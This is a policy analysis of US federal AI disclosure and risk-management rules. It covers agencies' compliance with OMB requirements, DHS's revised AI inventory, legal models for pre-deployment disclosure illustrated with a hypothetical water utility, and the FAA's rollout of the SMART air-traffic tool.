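FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Labor said it had all the safeguards in place and had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in the nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.

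Other agencies' answers were less convincing. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring was still in development. The State Department retired one high-impact use, and its entries for the other two had no information about appeals. Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and DHS had posted no updated inventories and did not reply. DHS had some excuse, because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept it because officials had known the deadline was coming.

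Two agencies changed labels instead. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, while its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That may well have been right, since Copilot is general office software and the original label looks cautious. But Energy made the change in the month when the label would have started to have consequences, and it did not answer FedScoop's questions. Without a published reason, outsiders can't tell whether an agency corrected a mistake or evaded the requirements.

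The only waiver FedScoop describes also came from Energy. It excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Energy classed the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need a waiver.

If Labor's account is accurate, the duty to stop halted some systems. Nobody has clearly shown that a register has done the same. But the memo sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and agencies that missed it seem to have faced no consequence beyond an unflattering article.

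### How Homeland Security revised its inventory

DHS had the most to lose from the deadline. Immigration agents had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, since May 2025. In January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not finished the app's impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. That month ICE also began using AI to score job applicants' résumés, although its inventory listed the tool's pre-deployment testing as in progress.

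DHS posted a revised inventory in July, three months late. It filled in most of the missing risk fields but also changed the status of several systems. The table is based on FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

| System | What DHS changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile identity tool for travellers | Downgraded from high-impact; earlier risk answers erased | None |
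| Consular database for screening visa applicants | Downgraded from high-impact | It acts as an advanced search function, not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE licence plate reader | Moved back from deployed to pilot; risk answers erased | None |
| ICE live translation | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | None reported, but the entry names the vendor, the risks and the precautions |
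| Airport screening tool called Answer Engine | Upgraded to high-impact | None, but DHS described the safeguards |
| AskTSA, which sorted customers' questions | Deleted | None |

The licence plate reader is the most important case for anyone designing a rule. It had been operating since September 2025, so about ten months later it was hardly a new trial. ICE may have narrowed its use, but pilot status also let the tool keep running without the safeguards a deployed system needed to stay in use. The erased answers had all read "in progress", so erasing them removed little information about the tool itself, but it did remove the evidence that ICE had been running it with the safeguards unfinished.

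Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, was more troubled by the traveller identity tool, because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence of it. Reporters noticed only because they could compare the new inventory with January's. An agency that changes a label should have to leave the old answers in place and record the date of the change and the reason for it.

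Bowman also gave DHS credit for revising the inventory instead of leaving it for a year. He thought the upgrade of Answer Engine made the inventory more honest, and called the translation entry "what a good disclosure looks like". But ICE had used the translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory listed it as running, so this summer's description came too late to help anyone whose answers the tool mistranslated last autumn.

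The entry closest to a critical operational role, a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water, drew less comment. The Coast Guard retired the tool. Its earlier entry had listed it as a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2024.

#### Who can challenge a determination

A doubtful determination can still stand, because OMB's memo gives outsiders no way to reopen it. DHS says that ELITE, a tool made by Palantir, only produces tidy address data and isn't a principal basis for significant decisions. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) contrasts this with press reports and officers' sworn testimony that ICE also uses ELITE to find areas with many potential targets. If officers choose where to go because of the tool, its output looks very much like a principal basis. The public record doesn't show how often they do. Froude (2026),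 in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS relies on a fallacy when it cites human review as grounds for a lower classification. OMB's wording supports that criticism, since a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

A central office can also weaken the test for every agency at once. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is likely not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact, so an agency could now cite OPM's memo to rebut that presumption.

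DHS has since given itself broader power to waive its own AI rules. Its revised directive, which took effect in September, allows the chief AI officer to waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact systems. But in the article, Bowman objects that the directive requires no review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no public notice and no expiry date.

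In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, a Just Security analysis, that DHS and ICE had not met even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the Government Accountability Office had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an agency can fill in a required field without telling readers much. DHS now says of Mobile Fortify that it has established "sufficient monitoring protocols" for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it gives no results or error rate.

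An auditor with access to internal files can find omissions that readers of public reports can't. EconoTimes mentions an earlier audit in which the DHS inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had left out of its public reporting without a formal justification. But inspectors general can only recommend changes, not order an agency to switch anything off.

### Gates that outsiders can enforce

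#### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, is the best-known American law that requires agencies to publish a document before making a decision. A federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before it approves a major project with significant environmental effects. It publishes a draft, takes comments and then publishes a final version. For decades, regulations also generally required agencies to wait 30 days after publishing the final version before deciding. People the project would harm can sue, and a judge who finds the statement missing or inadequate can cancel the approval.

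In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court explained that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones, so judges can't use it to block a project for being a bad idea. A publication rule for AI would have the same limit. The utility could launch a system with a serious known weakness, as long as it disclosed the weakness first.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of eastern Utah. The impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court had rejected it for neglecting the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, and that judges must defer substantially to agencies on how much detail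 to include. It added that a flaw in a statement does not necessarily invalidate the approval.

After that ruling, a similar law for AI would probably catch a missing disclosure more reliably than one that lacks detail. Legislators could partly fix this by requiring specific items that a judge can check without second-guessing an engineer, such as the number of trials, the date of the last night drill and the reviewers' names.

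The Act is a worse model for speed. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that statements completed from 2010 to 2018 took an average of four and a half years. Agencies that expect a lawsuit have good reason to write at length. Congress didn't impose page limits and a two-year deadline until 2023. A vendor might replace its dosing software several times in four years, so a rule for AI should require a short, fixed set of documents and give challengers perhaps 30 days to sue.

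#### Privacy impact assessments

Privacy impact assessments look like a closer match, because they are about software. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, a federal agency must complete one before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable personal information, and must publish it if practicable. The steps are in the right order, but the Act does not specify who may enforce it.

In 2017 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, sued to stop a presidential commission from collecting voter records without an assessment. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that EPIC lacked standing, meaning an injury of its own that a court could remedy. The court reasoned that Congress had designed the assessments to protect the people whose data agencies collect, and that EPIC was not one of them. EPIC sued again over a planned census question about citizenship, this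 time on behalf of its members, and lost on standing in 2019.

A lawsuit can still prompt an agency to produce a missing document. In January 2025, federal employees sued the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) over a new system for emailing the whole workforce. The system had no privacy assessment. OPM produced one within two weeks, after it had already started using the system, and a judge then declined to halt the system.

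The utility's customers would have a better case than EPIC because they drink the water. A law could strengthen their case by giving each customer a right to the documents, since American courts have long let people sue for information a statute entitles them to. State courts would hear most disputes about a city's utility, and many of those courts have looser rules on standing than federal courts.

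The content of a privacy assessment transfers less well, because a controller that reads only flow and temperature handles no personal data and would not need one. The assessments may need changes even where privacy is at stake. The Government Accountability Office has suggested adding AI-specific considerations to them, according to ExecutiveGov.

#### Permits

A weakness of both laws is that the system runs unless somebody sues. A permit requirement would keep it off until a regulator approves it. Nuclear plants are licensed this way, and many American states already require water utilities to get approval before altering a treatment plant. A state could bar the regulator from approving an AI controller until the utility has published its disclosure. This would cost little, and enforcement wouldn't depend on a resident who can afford a lawyer. But the regulator might lack the staff or the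 nerve to refuse, so customers should keep the right to sue.

### The cost of waiting

Every gate delays good systems as well as bad ones. Suppose the utility's operators let chlorine stray outside its limits on 12 days a year. The AI failed on one of its 60 days in shadow mode, which is a rate of about six days a year. If both rates held, a 30-day wait would cost about half a day of badly treated water:

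(12 − 6) / 12 = 0.5

Suppose a hidden fault would cause 20 bad days before anyone noticed it. The wait is worthwhile if outsiders have more than a 0.5/20, or 2.5 per cent, chance of finding such a fault in time. That seems plausible for the first system of its kind, but it may not be for the fortieth plant to install the same release.

Whether to wait also depends on how bad the present service is. If operators strayed outside the limits on 60 days a year, a month's delay would add 4.5 bad days, and the chance of finding a fault would have to exceed 22 per cent to justify it. Such a utility should shorten the wait and also ask why its operators stray outside the limits so often.

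People who complain about delay usually assume that the AI is safer, but someone has to show that it is. The one failure in 60 days is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 8 per cent, or 29 days a year, far worse than the operators' rate. The utility can support its claim only with more testing, and publishing the tests would let others check it. During the 30 days, it can still get part of the benefit by letting the AI advise while operators set the dose.

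Sometimes waiting for publication would be dangerous. If the old controller broke down and the utility couldn't staff manual dosing around the clock, the AI might be the safest option left. The rule should then allow an emergency start with the regulator's consent, a public notice the same day and an automatic end after 14 days. OMB's waiver covers a similar case, in which a safeguard would increase overall risk. A waiver needs a second person's agreement and a date on which it lapses automatically, but under M-25-21, the official who granted it can keep renewing it.

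Stopping a system can also do harm. If the Coast Guard's tool helped crews find people in the water, retiring it took that help away, and the Coast Guard should explain what has replaced it.

### When a true disclosure becomes false

A disclosure describes the system only as it was when the utility published it. In M-25-21, OMB defines a "significant modification" as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which an agency uses it, that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This is a good test because it depends on whether readers would now believe something untrue, however much code has changed. It also covers changes outside the software.

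| Change at the waterworks | What it could make false | What should happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the control software | The version label; how the AI responds to a lost signal | Repeat the sensor-fault tests and publish the new label |
| Retrained model | Nearly every test result | Replay the archive, run a month in shadow mode, review the changes and give 30 days' notice |
| Permitted range widened from 0.8–1.2 to 0.7–1.4 milligrams per litre | The degree of authority; the time that operators have to respond | New tests, a new drill and 30 days' notice |
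| One night technician's job cut | The fallback plan | A new drill, with the AI only advising until the utility passes it |
| Water from a new well | The operating limits; the evidence that the training data suit the plant | Shadow mode with the mixed water |

OMB's requirements are weaker than its definition. Agencies must plan how they will reassess a system after a significant modification, but they don't have to tell the public, and they only have to update their inventories once a year. Each agency also decides what counts as significant. Under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance generally don't count as a substantial modification. The utility could do the same for routine work, such as recalibrating a sensor, by listing in its disclosure the changes it may make without notice.

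If ten updates each raised the usual dose by 0.01 milligrams per litre, nobody would call any one of them significant, but together they would raise it by 0.1. The utility should therefore compare each release with the last one that reviewers fully tested, not just the one before it.

The worst case is a change that the utility doesn't know about. Suppose the vendor connects overnight and replaces the model. The disclosure still describes release B, with its 2,000 days of replay and its reviewers' findings, but release C is now setting the dose. Almost everything the utility has published about the system's performance may be wrong, even though nobody there has lied. A change of supplier can have the same effect. Winvale, a consultancy, notes that GSA's March draft would have made contractors give 30 days' notice before changing a service provider.

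The utility's contract forbids unapproved updates, but the utility should also have a way to detect them. If the AI runs on the plant's own computers, an engineer can take a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if any file does. The pump controller can then reject dosing commands from software whose fingerprint is not on its approved list. If the utility adds a fingerprint to that list only after publishing the documents for that release, the controller will enforce the publication rule.

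If the AI runs on the vendor's servers, the utility can't inspect the files, but it can send the AI the same 200 stored readings every night and compare the doses with those from the approved release. If an update changed the dose in 2 per cent of conditions, the chance that 200 randomly chosen readings would reveal it is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 per cent. If it changed the dose in only one condition in a thousand, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent, so the engineers should make sure the set includes readings from floods and broken sensors. When a dose differs, operators should switch to manual dosing and mark the register entry "suspended" until the vendor explains what it changed.

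## A real case: the US air traffic tool SMART

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) switched on SMART in September 2026, after a cabinet secretary had already promised the public fewer delays. The invented water utility can publish on time because nobody outside it is waiting for the launch. The FAA's record is therefore a more realistic test of what an agency will publish in advance.

### From quiet project to national system

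In April 2026 The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the FAA was "quietly developing" AI software to manage air traffic. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford was leading the project personally, and Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had first alluded to the work publicly on 17 April.

After that, the FAA was more open. Its press release of 22 June, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), named Air Space Intelligence as the winner, explained SMART's purpose and pointed readers to a fact sheet. The contract covers both a new data system for the FAA's national command centre and SMART, which works within that system. It runs for 12 years and is worth nearly $876 million, according to FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization* (2026), and the company expected to deploy both products fully within 24 months.

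The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September, 13 weeks after announcing the contract. Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national use. On 10 November, 50 days into that period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

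The earlier plan was to start with high-level airspace and expand "as the process is validated", according to Broderick in *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. The FAA may have learned enough in 50 days to justify the expansion, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing which results it was waiting for.

### What SMART does

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where too many aircraft will need the same airspace. For example, if it predicts that storms will close part of the sky at five o'clock, it might suggest that some flights leave later or take a longer route around the storms.

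FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to individual air traffic facilities. Local managers there accept or decline them. Controllers still keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and the FAA says SMART cannot replace them or take control of an aircraft.

On paper, SMART only advises, and more people check its advice than would check a chlorine dose. How well they catch bad advice depends on what they know. A manager who receives a recommendation without the forecast behind it may have little reason to refuse it, and the third person to see the recommendation may assume that the first two checked it.

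The FAA said on 10 November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes (30 hours in total) and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. The reported figures don't include how many recommendations staff declined or how many reroutes delayed a flight. The savings must be estimates, since nobody can observe how long the same flight would have taken on its original route.

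Even if all 180 reroutes went well, the rule of three puts the upper bound for the rate of bad reroutes at 3/180, or one in 60. The trial covered one region for seven autumn weeks, so it can't have included a winter storm. These results are a reasonable basis for continuing a trial but weak evidence for national use.

### What the lawmakers asked

On 9 October, 25 lawmakers wrote to Duffy and Bedford, asking them to pause SMART and answer a list of questions by 19 October. They had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. They also objected to the choice of Washington, where a collision between an airliner and a military helicopter had killed 67 people in January 2025. The letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) posted online, asks about:

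- the formal in-service decision, the FAA's approval to start using a new system: whether anyone made one, who, when and on what basis
- the safety risk management document, and whether anyone had signed it
- any safety or purchasing steps that officials waived or shortened to meet the launch date
- which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA validated them, and how they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage
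- what training staff received, and whether the FAA consulted airports, airlines and the controllers' union
- whether staff can override a recommendation after local managers accept it, and how the FAA documents overrides
- which measures would decide whether the 90-day evaluation had succeeded

The safety risk management document is probably the most useful item on the list. Before the FAA changes the air traffic system, its staff are supposed to identify the hazards the change could create, rate their severity and likelihood, and explain how they will control each one. Managers then sign to accept the remaining risk. If the FAA completed this document for SMART, it has already written much of what a pre-deployment disclosure needs on failures and safeguards, and would mainly have to edit it for the public.

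The lawmakers also said several unnamed sources had told them that front-line workers learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. The FAA could settle the matter by publishing the date of each notice and the length of the training.

The letter's questions would be reasonable from anyone, and several are only requests for documents that federal rules may already require. Supporters of SMART might still discount the letter because it came from the opposition party.

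### What the FAA answered

On the day SMART launched, Virginia representative Don Beyer called for the FAA to suspend it. He talked to Bedford soon afterwards, and Graham (2026) reported on 2 October in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that the conversation had eased some of his worries. A week later Beyer still helped lead the letter, and asked the FAA to publish independently verified test results. Published results would give passengers and outside engineers something to check, which a private briefing does not.

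The FAA's first reported response to the letter was an email to a newspaper, which said the agency was continuing to test SMART, train employees and assess the programme, according to Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. Testing and training should continue after a launch, so this isn't a sign of trouble, but the email didn't answer the question of how much of either the FAA had finished before 21 September.

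On 13 October, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted auditors to examine the FAA's safety risk management for SMART, its measures of performance and its deployment strategy. Auditors could obtain documents that the public can't, but SMART would be running while they worked. The FAA expanded the system four weeks later, and its announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

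Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. Flights were cancelled for an estimated 1.5 million passengers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That explanation is plausible, and nobody seems to have produced evidence against it, but the FAA had to give it in the middle of a crisis. If even a one-sentence description of SMART's connections had already been published, people could have checked the claim against something written before anyone had a reason to be defensive.

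Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they had "yet to receive any substantive information proving the system was properly validated". They asked for a reply by 30 November with the validation data and the safeguards that would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. If those reports are true, the retaliation could harm disclosure as well as the employees, because a list of known failures will leave out any that staff are unwilling to report.

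The FAA declined to comment to reporters and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. A direct response may satisfy Congress, but the public would see it only if someone released it.

### The public record, item by item

The table compares the FAA's public statements with what a full pre-deployment disclosure would contain. "Not found" means the item does not appear in the June press release, the fact sheet or press reports of the FAA's later statements. The comparison leaves out testimony to Congress and the Transportation Department's AI inventory, so some missing items may appear there.

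| Item | Status | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefits | Published | Fewer delays, less fuel and less work for controllers |
| Degree of authority | Partly published | SMART advises and local managers may decline; nothing on how often they do |
| Finding on whether SMART is high-impact | Not found | Only the lawmakers' request for it |
| Impact assessment | Not found | Benefits, but no account of possible harms |
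| Description of the system and its data | Partly published | The vendor, the kinds of data and the use of cloud computing; nothing on the type of model or who may change it |
| Test results by failure mode | Not found | Average savings from 180 reroutes |
| Fallback | Not found | Controllers still separate aircraft; no plan for losing SMART |
| Independent review | Not found | The FAA's statement that it is assessing the programme |
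| List of what the FAA withheld | Not found | Nothing |
| Register entry | Not checked | |
| Dated and signed decision to start | Partly published | The launch date, but not who approved it or on what basis |

An inventory entry would probably fill few of these gaps. Readers could have learned from it that SMART was coming, but not the results of tests that nobody had yet run. The last annual inventories were due in January 2026, before the contract, and OMB asks about testing and review only for fully deployed systems. The Transportation Department had also posted no update by the April deadline for high-impact AI.

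The FAA has published the details that make SMART attractive. In its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the agency promises better planning and quicker recovery from bad weather, but doesn't mention any way the software could be wrong. This is not surprising, since a fact sheet is partly an advertisement, but there seems to be no other document for readers who want to know more.

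Even a harmless detail like SMART's operating limits can get lost. In June, an FAA adviser said the first demonstration would focus on airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Daleo's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. Launch coverage instead described the area by its three airports. Both descriptions could be right, since many flights cross Washington at high altitude without landing there. In a disclosure, the FAA would state the limit, and it would have to update the disclosure if the limit changed.

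The missing fallback plan may be less alarming than it looks, because staff could probably return to their old methods, with more delays, if SMART failed tomorrow. The FAA managed traffic without SMART until September, and the fact sheet describes it as a "planning layer" alongside existing systems. But the same contract will give the command centre a new data system that SMART works within, and returning to the old methods will be harder once the FAA retires older tools and staff get used to the forecasts. A fallback plan should state which tools the FAA will keep and when staff last worked a busy day without SMART.

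Even if full disclosure is too much to ask of a scheduling tool, the short version for advisory systems would still need test errors and override rates, and the FAA's public statements contain neither.

Delaying the launch by 30 days to publish first would not have done much harm either, judging by the FAA's figures. SMART helped reroute 3.6 flights a day in its first 50 days, so the delay would have affected about 108 flights and added 18 hours to their total flying time. This estimate leaves out any relief for controllers, which may be the larger benefit, and it would be higher for a national launch. But the FAA had 13 weeks between the contract and the first use, and could have fitted most of the 30 days into them if testing had finished earlier.

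### Is SMART high-impact?

The FAA has a reasonable case that it isn't. Local managers decide what to do with each recommendation, and they can consider things SMART may have missed. Under the "principal basis" test, AI may not count if it is only one of several inputs to a decision. A bad recommendation would usually delay flights without bringing aircraft dangerously close, because controllers would still keep them apart. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) report in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* that a participant in the project said in May that it was not focused on "safety critical functions".

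But the lawmakers pointed out that OMB presumes traffic control systems to be high-impact, and a system can be high-impact even if people review its output. The FAA bought SMART because its staff were trying to combine information from many screens and spreadsheets. If a flight changes its route only because SMART found a conflict that nobody else had noticed, SMART would seem to be the principal basis for the change.

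Bad forecasts can also affect safety, though less directly. If the forecast missed a storm and too many aircraft headed for the same airspace, controllers would have to hold or divert them at short notice, which makes mistakes more likely. Officials have promised that SMART will reduce stress on controllers, but bad forecasts could presumably increase it.

In April, Duffy said a controller would get a notice, up to two hours before a conflict, to change one aircraft's path slightly. That sounds closer to a controller's work than "scheduling" suggests. But Duffy was describing software still in development, and the recommendations now go through managers instead, so it would be unfair to classify the finished system by that remark.

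On balance, SMART looks high-impact. The argument that it isn't a principal basis for decisions seems weak for reroutes that staff would not have thought of themselves. The argument that its effects are minor is stronger, but it depends on how controllers cope when the forecast is wrong, which the missing tests should show. The FAA could also have claimed OMB's pilot exemption for the Washington launch, but the exemption became very hard to claim once SMART covered the whole country.

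If the department disagrees, OMB's rules let it make a written determination and publish a summary of its reasons. Either answer would give the public something to read. The present situation is the least satisfactory, because people outside the FAA have to argue about the classification without knowing whether the department has made one.

### What the FAA could publish safely

Security is a stronger reason for caution here than for most government software. Auditors from the department's inspector general examined 45 FAA systems and found the agency was not applying all the basic security controls, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds*. These systems are "high-impact" in a different sense, a security rating for systems whose failure would do severe damage. The audit ended in January 2026, before SMART was working,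 but SMART takes in data from many sources, and some may be old and hard to protect. The FAA promised to carry out the auditors' recommendations by the end of 2026.

An intruder who couldn't reach a controller's screen might instead try to corrupt a weather or schedule feed to make SMART recommend sending too much traffic to one place. The restricted annex should therefore hold the list of feeds, their connections and the checks that detect false data. Most of what the lawmakers asked for is much less sensitive.

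| Missing item | Safe to publish | For the restricted annex |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact finding and in-service decision | The documents, with dates, names and reasons | Probably nothing |
| Test results | Number of trials, weather conditions, error rates | Results of simulated attacks on particular feeds |
| Safety risk management document | Accidental hazards, their ratings and who accepted the risk | Hazards that someone could cause deliberately |
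| Outage plan | Whether facilities can work without SMART, and the last drill's result | Network layout and the steps for disconnecting it |
| Training and overrides | Hours of training, and the share of advice that staff declined | Staffing at particular facilities |
| Steps waived or shortened | Each step and the reason | Any unfinished security test, until the FAA completes it |

The last row is the hardest to divide. Passengers should know if officials shortened a safety review to meet a launch date. But announcing that officials skipped a test of SMART's defences would show attackers where to try first. The FAA could publish how many steps it shortened, name the safety ones, and show the inspector general the rest.

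The type of model would be the easiest fact to release, because one sentence naming it would give an attacker almost no help. The lawmakers who asked for an audit worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a fault people associate with language models. A forecasting model trained on past traffic would fail in other ways, for example by making poor predictions about a storm unlike any in its data. Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", which may be meant to reassure people, but an engineer can't tell from that which of these faults to look for.

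The original 90 days end on 20 December 2026. The FAA could still publish its measures of success before then, along with the number of recommendations that staff have declined. If it chooses the measures after seeing the results, it could pick the ones on which SMART did well.
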